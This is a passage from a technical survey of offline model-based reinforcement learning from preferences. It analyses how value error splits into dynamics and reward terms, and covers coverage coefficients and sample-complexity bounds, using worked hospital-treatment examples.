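$$V^{\pi}_{T,R} - V^{\pi}_{\hat{T},\hat{R}} = \underbrace{\langle d - \hat{d},\, R\rangle}_{\text{dynamics term}} + \underbrace{\langle \hat{d},\, R - \hat{R}\rangle}_{\text{reward term}}$$

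The loss can be split exactly into dynamics error and reward error in two ways. Order A measures the dynamics error under the estimated reward and the reward error on true trajectories, while Order B measures the dynamics error under the true reward and the reward error on the learned model's trajectories.

Reinforcement learning theory has long used results of this kind, called simulation lemmas, to compare one policy's value in two environments. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a version of order A as an equality. Ren and Xie use a related result that needs no dynamics model. They evaluate Bellman errors under the learned reward, on the states and actions that the comparator and behaviour policies visit in the true environment.

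For example, suppose a treatment leads to a good outcome with probability 0.8, but the model estimates this probability as 0.5. The true rewards are 1 for the good outcome and 0 for the bad one, and the estimated rewards are 0.6 and 0.2. The true value is 0.8 and the estimated value is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, a gap of 0.4.

| | Dynamics term | Reward term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
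| Order A | $0.3 \times 0.6 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ | $0.8 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.28$ | 0.40 |
| Order B | $0.3 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 0 = 0.30$ | $0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$ | 0.40 |

The two orders correspond to which error the learner corrects first, and whichever it corrects second appears to matter more. Correcting the dynamics first raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.52, and correcting the reward then raises it to 0.80. Correcting the reward first raises the estimate only to 0.50, and correcting the dynamics then adds the remaining 0.30.

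### The interaction term

The dynamics term is larger in order B than in order A by

$$\langle d - \hat{d},\, R - \hat{R}\rangle,$$

and the reward term is smaller by the same amount. In the example this interaction term is $0.3 \times 0.4 + (-0.3) \times (-0.2) = 0.18$. The model moves probability from the good outcome to the bad one, and the estimated reward understates how much better the good outcome is. Each mistake hides part of the cost of the other.

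Reward error therefore accounts for 70 per cent of the gap in order A and 25 per cent in order B, and neither figure is more correct. A hospital could divide the interaction equally, which gives 0.21 for dynamics and 0.19 for reward. The reward term would then, however, be an average over true and simulated trajectories, and bounding it would require good reward estimates on both.

The interaction is zero if either error is zero. It is also zero if $\hat{R}$ is off by the same constant everywhere, because $d$ and $\hat{d}$ each sum to 1 at every step, so the constant cancels in their difference. The constant does change the reward term, which is why methods based on comparisons subtract a reference value. Zhan and colleagues subtract the average reward over a fixed distribution of trajectories. Kang and Oh similarly subtract the reward error on the behaviour policy's trajectories from the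 reward error on the optimal policy's.

Subtracting a reference changes the reward term but not the dynamics term. If the reference in the example is the bad outcome, the true relative value is still 0.8, while the estimate falls to $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$. The gap grows to 0.6, which splits into 0.12 and 0.48 under order A, and into 0.30 and 0.30 under order B. The interaction is still 0.18.

Because the interaction is a product of two errors, it shrinks faster than either. Halving both errors in the example puts the modelled probability at 0.65 and the estimated rewards at 0.8 and 0.1. The gap falls from 0.40 to 0.245, while the interaction falls to a quarter of its size, from 0.18 to 0.045. The choice of order therefore makes little difference to the attribution when there is plenty of data of both kinds, but with little data it can reverse the ranking of the two errors, as it does in the example.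 *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) finds the same structure in a harder problem, offline learning from records with hidden actions. The estimation error there splits exactly into a part that is linear in each component's error and a remainder that contains only products of errors.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show how the errors overlap in the worst case. They work with discounted rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, and with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$ and the next-state probabilities are wrong by at most $\epsilon_T$ in total absolute difference. The largest possible error in a policy's value is then

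$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, no value can exceed 100. A reward error of 0.1 alone can cause a value error of 10, and a transition error of 0.1 can cause one of 83.2. Together they can cause an error of 84.9, which is less than the sum of 93.2. In the worst case, the model wrongly predicts that the policy will drift into a state with no reward, so underestimating the reward of the good state adds little further error. The original simulation lemma bounds each error separately and adds the bounds, which gives 505. Most of the excess arises because the lemma accumulates transition errors over time until the total misplaced probability exceeds 1.

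Lobel and Parr's proof uses a third split, which measures the reward error only on the probability that the true and modelled distributions share. In the example, this is 0.5 on the good outcome and 0.2 on the bad one. The gap becomes $0.30 + 0.16 - 0.06$. The last term is never positive when rewards are non-negative, so they drop it. This gives the tightest worst-case bound on a policy's value, but the bound is no longer a sum of one dynamics error and one reward error, so a hospital could not tell from it what each dataset contributes.

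### Matching the order to the queries

Pace and colleagues analyse two ways of choosing which pairs of trajectories to show an expert. They use order A for the method that draws pairs from the logs and order B for their own method, Sim-OPRL, which simulates pairs in the learned model.

Order A suits logged queries because its reward term concerns trajectories in the true environment, which is where the logs come from. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Dividing its probability under $\pi^*$ by its probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ cancels the transitions and leaves

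$$\prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_b(a_h \mid s_h)}.$$

How well the queries match the optimal policy therefore depends only on how the two policies choose actions, though the product can be very large over a long horizon. In order B, each factor would also include the ratio of modelled to true transition probability, which is infinite if the model assigns positive probability to a transition that never happens.

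With simulated queries, the reward term in order B does not require coverage of the true environment. Order B measures reward error on trajectories from $\hat{T}$, and the learner can generate and query as many of these as it likes, even if the logs contain nothing similar. The dynamics term still requires the logs to cover the optimal policy.

In the example, order B has a smaller reward term but a larger dynamics term, 0.30 instead of 0.12. The larger dynamics term does not increase the bound, because Pace and colleagues replace whatever reward appears in that term with the maximum return $R_{\max}$, which gives the same bound in both orders. With rewards between 0 and 1, the shift of 0.3 in probability adds at most 0.30 to the loss under any reward. The guarantee for order A is then $0.30 + 0.28 = 0.58$, even if the reward term is known exactly, and the guarantee for order B is $0.30 +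 0.10 = 0.40$. Order B has the smaller guarantee because it moves the interaction from the reward term to the dynamics term, where the bound already covers it.

However, people can find simulated trajectories hard to judge. *RENEW* (2026) gives the example of two simulated routes to a goal, one of which takes 3 steps instead of 7 by passing through a wall. An annotator asked which route is better at the task may prefer the impossible one. The annotator may well be right that arriving sooner is better, but the simulated dynamics are wrong, and a preference for the shortcut can lead the policy to exploit that error. *RENEW* instead asks annotators which route is more physically realistic and uses their answers to train the dynamics model. These comparisons reduce the dynamics term, so not all human feedback addresses reward error.

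The order also matters for learners that make no use of coverage. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, ask how much of the error in a policy's predicted return comes from the dynamics model and how much from the reward model. For deterministic dynamics and discounted rewards, they prove that the error is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + c\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad c = \frac{m L_R}{1 - m L_T}, \qquad m = \gamma(1+L_\pi),$$

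where $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ are the largest one-step errors anywhere. The constants $L_R$, $L_T$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the reward, the next state and the policy's action can change with their inputs, and the result requires $m L_T < 1$.

Timor and colleagues' proof follows order B, so $L_R$ is a property of the true reward. But they present it as a property of the learned reward and advise designers to try to lower it. Order A would justify that advice because it measures the dynamics error under $\hat{R}$, which puts the smoothness of the learned reward into the bound.

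The bound held in all 525 test problems, but the median actual error was only 1.5 per cent of the bound. Replacing each part with its worst case can make the guarantee very loose, even when the split is exact.

Yang and colleagues begin with order B and then depart from it, which adds dynamics error to their bound. The theoretical version of their algorithm picks two policies on which the remaining rewards disagree and collects a comparison of trajectories that those policies produce in the true environment. The proof therefore has to convert a disagreement between estimated values into one between true values. Two policies under two rewards give four estimates, and replacing each with its true value adds an offline error. With the original dynamics term, there are five errors, so if each is 0.05, the dynamics contribute 0.25 to the bound.

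This conversion is looser than necessary for a learner with a single dynamics model. Moving from order B to order A in the example changes the reward term by 0.18, whereas summing the separate dynamics errors under the two rewards would allow a change of $0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42$. The proof also applies one error bound to every policy, although its coverage coefficient describes only the optimal policy. If the logs cover the queried policies poorly, the four extra errors could be much larger than the first.

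### Changing the comparator policy

Order B still has a drawback for a learner that chooses its own queries. Its reward term concerns the optimal policy $\pi^*$, which may look poor in the pessimistic model. Sim-OPRL asks only about policies in the candidate set, those that would be best in the pessimistic model under some reward still in $\mathcal{R}$, and this set may not include $\pi^*$. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, the set always includes $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the policy that is best in the pessimistic model under the true reward. A pessimistic learner would choose $\pi_{\text{off}}$ if it knew the reward.

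To move the reward term to $\pi_{\text{off}}$, let $L_R(\pi) = \min_{\tilde{T} \in \mathcal{T}} V^{\pi}_{\tilde{T},R}$ be the pessimistic value under the true reward, which $\pi_{\text{off}}$ maximises. The learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ maximises $L$, so $L(\hat{\pi})$ is at least $L(\pi_{\text{off}})$. Therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\pi^*) - V(\hat{\pi}) &\le V(\pi^*) - L(\hat{\pi}) \\
&\le V(\pi^*) - L(\pi_{\text{off}}) \\
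&= \big[V(\pi^*) - L_R(\pi_{\text{off}})\big] + \big[L_R(\pi_{\text{off}}) - L(\pi_{\text{off}})\big] \\
&\le \underbrace{\big[V(\pi^*) - L_R(\pi^*)\big]}_{\text{dynamics term}} + \underbrace{\big[L_R(\pi_{\text{off}}) - L(\pi_{\text{off}})\big]}_{\text{reward term}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The last step holds because $L_R(\pi_{\text{off}}) \geq L_R(\pi^*)$. The dynamics term is the optimal policy's dynamics error under the true reward. For the reward term, let $\hat{T}$ and $\hat{R}$ be the worst pair for $\pi_{\text{off}}$, and let $\hat{d}_{\text{off}}$ be the occupancy of $\pi_{\text{off}}$ under $\hat{T}$. Since $L_R(\pi_{\text{off}})$ is a minimum over models in $\mathcal{T}$, it is no higher than the value of $\pi_{\text{off}}$ under $\hat{T}$ and $R$. The reward term is therefore at most $\langle \hat{d}_{\text{off}},\, R - \hat{R}\rangle$, the reward error on simulated trajectories of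 $\pi_{\text{off}}$.

Pace and colleagues derive the same bound with a shorter proof, but one step is invalid. They split $V(\pi^*) - L(\pi^*)$ in order B, then replace $\pi^*$ with $\pi_{\text{off}}$ in the reward term on the grounds that $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is best in the model, which does not justify the replacement. Suppose $\pi^*$ has a true value of 0.8, and its value in the pessimistic model is 0.5 under the true reward and 0.1 under the estimated one. Suppose $\pi_{\text{off}}$ has a value of 0.6 in the model under both rewards. The reward error is then 0.4 for $\pi^*$ and 0 for $\pi_{\text{off}}$, and replacing a larger term with a smaller one is not a valid step in deriving an upper bound. The final bound still holds because the learner could have chosen $\pi_{\text{off}}$, so the policy it does choose has a lower bound of at least 0.6 and loses at most 0.2 relative to $\pi^*$.

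### When the errors cancel

More comparisons cannot lower the guarantee below the bound on the dynamics term, but the learned policy can do better than $\pi_{\text{off}}$ if its errors cancel. Pace and colleagues' counterexample has one decision between two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$. Each leads to a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0. The model's estimated probability of the good state is 0.5 for both actions, with a margin of 0.4 for $a_0$ and 0.1 for $a_1$.

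| | $a_0$ | $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of the good state, and true value | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probabilities the learner considers possible | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Worst-case value if the learner knows the reward | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Worst-case value if each reward could be anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

A learner given the true reward picks $a_1$ and loses 0.4. A learner with no information about the reward scores both actions at 0, and if it picks $a_0$ it loses nothing. So the loss of a learner given the true reward is not a lower bound on the final loss.

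This cancellation depends on a tie that the learner could equally well have broken the other way. No other set of rewards in this problem would make the learner strictly prefer $a_0$, because every probability it considers possible for $a_1$ is also possible for $a_0$, so the worst case for $a_0$ is never better than the worst case for $a_1$.

The conclusion also holds without a tie, for example when the ranges are 0.3–0.85 for $a_0$ and 0.35–0.95 for $a_1$, and two rewards still fit the comparisons: the true one, and one that gives 0 for the good state and 0.5 for the bad state. If the learner knows the true reward, the worst cases are 0.3 and 0.35, so it picks $a_1$ and again loses 0.4. If it considers both rewards, the worst cases are $0.15 \times 0.5 = 0.075$ for $a_0$ and $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$ for $a_1$. It then strictly prefers $a_0$ and loses nothing, but only because of the false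 reward.

The original counterexample is also an extreme case of disagreement between the two orders. With the reward estimate at 0 everywhere and the worst-case probability of 0.1 for $a_0$, the gap for the optimal action is 0.8. Order A assigns all of it to the reward, because shifting probability between two states doesn't change the estimated return when both have an estimated reward of 0. Order B assigns 0.7 to the dynamics and 0.1 to the reward. Switching the reward term to $\pi_{\text{off}}$, which here takes $a_1$, raises that term to 0.4 and the total to 1.1, which exceeds the largest possible loss for any policy. The change of comparator makes the reward term easier to control with simulated queries, but it does not always tighten the bound.

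### Conditions for separating the errors

The identities behind orders A and B are algebraic and hold for any estimates. Turning them into a guarantee requires the confidence sets for dynamics and reward to both contain the true values. If each set fails to do so with probability at most $\delta/2$, the probability that at least one fails is at most $\delta$, by the union bound. Pace and colleagues divide their error probability this way, as do Kang and Oh. The union bound does not require the two failures to be independent, so the learner can estimate dynamics and reward from the same trajectories, as Zhan and colleagues do.

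Dividing the error probability between the two sets, from $\delta = 0.05$ to $0.025$ each, widens a one-sided Hoeffding margin by only about 11 per cent. Without this division, two sets with 95 per cent confidence each would guarantee only 90 per cent together.

If either set excludes the truth, the lower bound can fail even when the other set is accurate. Suppose the learner knows the dynamics perfectly but $\mathcal{R}$ excludes the true reward, so that a policy with a true value of 0.4 gets a supposed lower bound of 0.7. The optimal policy has a true value of 0.8 and a lower bound of 0.6, so the learner picks the worse policy and loses 0.4. The gap between the optimal policy's true value and its lower bound accounts for only 0.2 of this loss. The other 0.2 is part of the overestimate of the chosen policy's value, which pessimism was supposed to prevent.

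The split into occupancies and one-step rewards also requires the total reward to be a sum of one-step rewards. Suppose a treatment course earns a reward of 1 only if the patient is stable after both of two rounds, and half the patients are stable after each round. The value is 0.5 if the same patients are stable both times, and 0.25 if stability in one round is independent of stability in the other. The occupancies at each step are identical in the two cases, so they can't determine the value.

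For such rewards, the same bilinear identity applies to whole trajectories, where $d(\tau)$ is the probability of trajectory $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ is its reward. Both orders hold exactly as before, and Zhan and colleagues show that the learner still needs to estimate only one-step transitions. However, the optimal policy may have to depend on the patient's whole history, not just the current state. The identity fails for objectives that are not linear in the trajectory probabilities, such as the variance of the return.

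## Bounding the dynamics error

A learner that knows the reward can still lose up to the dynamics term, $V(\pi^*) - L_R(\pi^*)$, which is the amount by which the worst plausible model underestimates the optimal policy's value. There are two main ways to bound this term. A model-based learner keeps a set of transition models that fit the logs, while a value-based learner keeps a set of value functions without estimating transitions. In this section the reward is the true $R$, and $V_{\tilde{T}}(\pi)$ is short for $V^{\pi}_{\tilde{T},R}$.

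### A confidence set of transition models

The model-based learner starts with a class $\mathcal{F}_T$ of candidate transition functions, and the theory assumes that the true $T$ is one of them. Let $\hat{T}_{\text{ML}}$ be the candidate that makes the logs most probable. The confidence set contains every candidate that explains the logs almost as well:

$$\mathcal{T} = \Big\{\tilde{T} \in \mathcal{F}_T : \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\hat{T}_{\text{ML}}(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i)}{\tilde{T}(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i)} \le \beta\Big\}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\log(|\mathcal{F}_T|/\delta)}{N}.$$

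The true $T$ belongs to this set with probability at least $1-\delta$. To prove this, we divide the probability that a candidate gives the logged outcomes by the probability that the true model gives them. Averaged over the datasets that the true model could generate, this ratio is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds $|\mathcal{F}_T|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/|\mathcal{F}_T|$. Summing over all candidates, the probability that the ratio exceeds this threshold for at least one candidate is at most $\delta$. Pace and colleagues extend the argument to infinite classes by replacing $|\mathcal{F}_T|$ with a bracketing number, which is the number of pairs of upper and lower functions needed to enclose every candidate to within $1/N$.

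Suppose the hospital knows everything except the success rate of treatment B, and considers the 99 values from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. Its records show 80 successes in 100 patients. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is 0.076 and the set contains the rates from 0.62 to 0.92. Starting with B is worth 0.94 at the true rate of 0.8 and 0.796 at a rate of 0.62. The dynamics term is the difference, 0.144. A pessimistic learner would start with A, because doing so is worth 0.88, which is more than 0.796.

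Models in the set also predict well on the data. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of states and actions in the logs, and let $\|T - \tilde{T}\|_1$ be the total absolute difference between two predictions for the same state and action. Then, with high probability, every $\tilde{T}$ in $\mathcal{T}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[\|T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\|_1^2\big] \le \frac{c\log(|\mathcal{F}_T|/\delta)}{N}$$

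for some constant $c$. Roughly, a model whose predictions are off by $x$ loses at least $x^2/2$ in expected log-likelihood on each transition. After $N$ transitions it has fallen $Nx^2/2$ behind, and it stays in the set only if that is not much more than $\log(|\mathcal{F}_T|/\delta)$. The result treats the logged transitions as independent draws from $\mu$. Jiang and Xie describe this as a standard simplification, since successive transitions from one patient are in fact correlated.

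### The telescoping lemma

The telescoping lemma, a form of the simulation lemma, converts the error in one-step predictions into a bound on the error in a policy's value. It replaces the model with the true dynamics one transition at a time.

Fix a policy $\pi$ and a model $\tilde{T}$. Let $W_j$ be the policy's expected return if the first $j$ transitions follow the true $T$ and the rest follow $\tilde{T}$. An episode of $H$ decisions has $H-1$ transitions, so $W_0 = V_{\tilde{T}}(\pi)$ and $W_{H-1} = V(\pi)$. The total error is the sum of the differences between neighbours:

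$$V(\pi) - V_{\tilde{T}}(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{H-1}\big(W_j - W_{j-1}\big).$$

The two processes behind $W_j$ and $W_{j-1}$ are identical except at transition $j$. Both reach step $j$ under the true dynamics, and both continue under $\tilde{T}$ afterwards. If $\tilde{V}_{j+1}(s')$ is the policy's expected return from step $j+1$ onwards under $\tilde{T}$, then

$$W_j - W_{j-1} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}_{T,j}}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(T(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(s' \mid s,a)\big)\tilde{V}_{j+1}(s')\Big].$$

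With non-negative rewards, $\tilde{V}_{j+1}$ lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so the bracket is at most $R_{\max}\|T-\tilde{T}\|_1$. Adding up the steps gives

$$V(\pi) - V_{\tilde{T}}(\pi) \le R_{\max}\sum_{j=1}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}_{T,j}}\big[\|T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)\|_1\big].$$

In the hospital example, a model that puts B's success rate at 0.7 instead of 0.8 has a one-step error of $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. The highest possible return is 1.2, so the lemma bounds the value error by $0.2 \times 1.2 = 0.24$. The actual error is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. The bound is larger because it counts the misplaced 0.1 of probability twice, once for each state, and multiplies it by the highest return instead of by 0.8, the difference in value between being stable and being unstable. The bound is three times the actual error in a problem with a single transition, which is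 typical of how these bounds become loose.

The swaps can also run in the other order, with the model first and the true dynamics afterwards, which evaluates the errors along the model's trajectories instead of the true ones.

### From the data to the optimal policy's path

The logs limit the error under $\mu$, but the lemma needs the error under the optimal policy's occupancy. Let $d^*$ be that occupancy averaged over the steps. Pace and colleagues, following Zhan and colleagues, define the coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between the two errors for any candidate model:

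$$C_T = \sup_{\tilde{T}\in\mathcal{F}_T}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^*}\big[\|T-\tilde{T}\|_1\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\|T-\tilde{T}\|_1^2\big]}}.$$

Applying the lemma to the worst model in $\mathcal{T}$ for the optimal policy, then this ratio, then the error bound on the data gives

$$V(\pi^*) - L_R(\pi^*) \le H R_{\max}\, C_T\sqrt{\frac{c\log(|\mathcal{F}_T|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Because the reward enters only through $R_{\max}$, new comparisons never require the learner to recompute the bound.

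For example, with 500 hospital stays of 20 decisions each, $R_{\max} = 1$, $c = 1$, $\log(|\mathcal{F}_T|/\delta) = 10$ and perfect coverage ($C_T = 1$), the bound is 0.63, over half the largest possible return. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 20,000 stays. If $C_T$ were 10, the bound would be 6.3, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible return.

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, showed how far this approach extends. Their algorithm maximises the worst-case value over a set of models like $\mathcal{T}$, and its loss against any policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

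$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}_{\pi}\log(|\mathcal{F}_T|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

They work with discounted rewards between 0 and 1, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces both $H$ and $R_{\max}$. Their coefficient $C^{\dagger}_{\pi}$ is the ratio of the two mean squared errors and appears inside the square root. Since the square of a mean is never larger than the mean of the squares, $C_T^2 \le C^{\dagger}$ for the same policy and model class. Comparing coefficients from different papers requires checking whether each one is inside or outside the square root.

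Earlier guarantees that assumed only a correct model class also required the logs to cover every policy. Uehara and Sun's guarantee requires them to cover only the comparator. It holds for all comparators at once, including policies that depend on the patient's whole history, because the confidence set depends on the logs and not on which policies the learner considers. If the logs do not cover the optimal policy, they may still cover a good history-dependent policy, such as one that changes drug after two failures.

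A hospital may prioritise doing no worse than its current practice over approaching the optimum. Jiang and Xie discuss a variant for this purpose that maximises the worst case of $V_{\tilde{T}}(\pi) - V_{\tilde{T}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the models $\tilde{T}$ in $\mathcal{T}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the current policy. The current policy scores 0, so the chosen policy scores at least 0 in every model in $\mathcal{T}$, including the true one.

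The main drawback is computational, because finding the policy with the best worst case is a robust planning problem. Efficient methods for it mostly need small state spaces and uncertainty that is independent across states and actions. Jiang and Xie examine a natural algorithm for larger problems, which repeatedly finds the worst model for the current policy and then adjusts the policy. Its proof works only if the models differ just in their rewards, because when their transitions differ, the comparator's occupancy changes from round to round. Uncertainty about dynamics can therefore be harder to plan against than uncertainty about reward, apart from any difference in how much data each needs.

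### Keeping value functions instead of models

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids modelling transitions. Its learner has a class $\mathcal{Q}$ of functions $f(s,a)$, each a guess at the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The correct function, $Q^{\pi}$, satisfies the Bellman equation $f = \mathbb{B}^{\pi}f$, where $\mathbb{B}^{\pi}$ is the Bellman backup with $f$ averaged over the actions $\pi$ takes in the next state.

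The difference $f - \mathbb{B}^{\pi}f$ is the Bellman error. For each policy $\pi$, the learner keeps the functions $f$ whose mean squared Bellman error on the logs is close to zero. It sets $L(\pi)$ to the lowest starting value among them, then picks the policy with the highest $L(\pi)$.

The obvious estimate of the Bellman error is unreliable. It averages the squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and the reward plus the value of the recorded next state. Because the next state is random, even the correct function gets a positive error, and a wrong function can get a smaller one. In the hospital example, the correct last-round values are 1 for stable patients and 0.2 for unstable ones. Among patients who start with B, this method gives the correct function an error of 0.102, summed over both rounds. A function with last-round values of 0.92 and 0.52 gets an error of only 0.051, because its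 next-state values vary less.

Xie and colleagues remove the noise by subtracting the smallest error that any function in $\mathcal{Q}$ achieves when predicting the same targets. This works only if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains a close approximation to $\mathbb{B}^{\pi}f$ for each of its members $f$, a condition called Bellman completeness. Unlike the requirement that $\mathcal{Q}$ contain $Q^{\pi}$, this condition can break when functions are added to $\mathcal{Q}$, since each new function needs its own backup in the class. The learner can't simply drop the condition, however. Jiang and Xie describe a problem in which the usual iterative method for estimating $Q^{\pi}$ diverges, even with infinite data and a one-parameter linear class that contains $Q^{\pi}$ exactly. They also cite a proof that good coverage and a class containing $Q^{\pi}$ are not enough, in general, for any method to estimate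 a policy's value efficiently.

The rest of the argument parallels the model-based one. The error in a policy's estimated starting value equals the sum of the Bellman errors along its true trajectories, by the same unrolling that yielded the three sources of loss earlier. The coverage coefficient is now a ratio of Bellman errors:

$$C_Q(\pi) = \max_{f\in\mathcal{Q}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}\big[(f-\mathbb{B}^{\pi}f)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(f-\mathbb{B}^{\pi}f)^2\big]}.$$

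With $H$ again in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and apart from constants, the loss against any policy $\pi$ in the learner's policy class $\Pi$ is at most

$$H R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{C_Q(\pi)\log(|\mathcal{Q}||\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

This guarantee has the same form as the model-based one, except that it depends on the size of the policy class, because each policy has its own set of value functions.

Xie and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for policies that the data only partly cover. It splits the policy's occupancy into a part that the data cover and a remainder. The covered part contributes a term like the one above. The remainder contributes a term that depends on how much the surviving value functions differ there, and is zero if they are all the same. The bound holds for every split, and therefore for the best one, so the algorithm does not have to choose one.

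Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a penalty in every state, whereas this method is pessimistic only about the total reward from the starting state. In linear problems with few actions, this reduces the data needed by a factor of about $d$, the number of features. But searching over all policies is impractical, and the error bound for the version that Xie and colleagues designed for practical use shrinks more slowly. In the general case it shrinks as $N^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as much data instead of four times as much.

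The model-based approach has another advantage when the reward is learned from comparisons. The reward appears in every Bellman error, so a value-based learner has to rebuild its sets whenever its reward estimate changes, and $\mathcal{Q}$ must be complete for every reward the learner might consider. The model-based learner's set $\mathcal{T}$ stays the same when the reward estimate changes. But assuming that $\mathcal{F}_T$ contains the true dynamics is demanding, because it requires a correct description of everything that happens next, not only of what affects the return. Pace and colleagues chose the model-based approach, while Yang and colleagues based their theory on Bellman errors.

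### What the data must cover

Without pessimism, both bounds would contain the largest coefficient of any policy, and in some environments that coefficient is large for every dataset. Jiang and Xie's example is a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and 20 steps, there are $2^{20}$ paths, about a million. No matter how the logged episodes are distributed, at least one path makes up no more than a millionth of them, so the policy that follows it has a coefficient of at least a million. But if half the logged episodes follow the best path, the best policy's coefficient is 2.

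*The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a property of the environment called coverability, which is the smallest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. Coverability never exceeds the number of state–action pairs. It can be far smaller if a few hidden states drive the dynamics, as in a video game whose many possible screen images reflect a small internal state.

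The coefficients above also differ from the simplest measure of coverage, the density ratio $\max_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, which compares how often each state-action pair occurs under the policy and in the data. The density ratio is an upper bound on $C^{\dagger}$ and $C_Q$, and its square root is an upper bound on $C_T$. It does not account for what the learner can infer about one action from another.

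Suppose a drug comes in a single and a double dose, and the policy under consideration always gives the double dose. The learner knows that half of untreated patients recover and assumes that the recovery rate rises in proportion to the dose, so its models differ only in the slope. If a model's slope is wrong by $e$, its one-step error is $2e$ for a single dose and $4e$ for a double dose. With 1% of the records on the double dose,

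$$C^{\dagger} = \frac{(4e)^2}{0.99\,(2e)^2 + 0.01\,(4e)^2} = \frac{16}{4.12} \approx 3.9,$$

while the density ratio is 100.

| Share of records on the double dose | Density ratio | $C^{\dagger}$ with proportional effects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 3.9 |
| 0% | infinite | 4 |

Even if no patient ever received the double dose, the policy's coverage coefficient is finite, because the slope can be estimated from single-dose data. This guarantee depends on the assumption that the effect is proportional to the dose. If the double dose is toxic, the true dynamics are not in the model class, and the error bound that the small coefficient multiplies no longer holds. For a learner that treats the two doses as unrelated, the coverage coefficient is again the density ratio.

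Some coefficients are even smaller. Jiang and Xie give one that averages the Bellman errors along the policy's path before squaring them, so overestimates in some states cancel underestimates in others. Xie and colleagues' Bellman-consistent method can use this coefficient, but pessimistic value iteration cannot, because it penalizes uncertainty in each state separately.

### The best possible rates for small problems

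In tabular problems, where the learner estimates each of $S$ states separately, theorists know almost exactly how much data is necessary. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a pessimistic model-based algorithm needs about

$$N \approx \frac{H^4 S C^*}{\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions to bring the loss below $\varepsilon$, and that no algorithm can manage with fewer in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $C^*$ is the density ratio for the optimal policy, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the dynamics may change from step to step. (Li and colleagues use a slightly smaller version of $C^*$.) *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states the same result as $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2$, because it counts episodes.

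Earlier pessimistic algorithms needed $H^6SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ transitions, which is 400 times the optimal number when $H = 20$. One improved algorithm reached the optimal rate, but only once the dataset exceeded about $H^9SC^*$ transitions, or $10^{15}$ with 20 steps, 1,000 states and $C^* = 2$. Li and colleagues' algorithm is optimal at every sample size. Part of the improvement comes from a penalty based on the estimated variance of the next state's value. A Hoeffding margin is wide enough for this value to vary over its full range at every step. But the variances along a trajectory add up to the variance of the total return, which is at most $H^2$, so for most steps the variation must be much smaller than the worst case.

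The lower bound is restrictive for a hospital with 10,000 transitions and 20 decisions per stay. No policy can lose more than $H$, so a guarantee is informative only if $\varepsilon < H$. This requires $N$ to exceed about $H^2SC^* = 400\,SC^*$, which allows only about 25 states even with perfect coverage. Constants could shift this figure considerably, but a realistic description of an intensive-care patient has far more than 25 states. Any useful guarantee at this scale must rely on assumptions about how states resemble each other.

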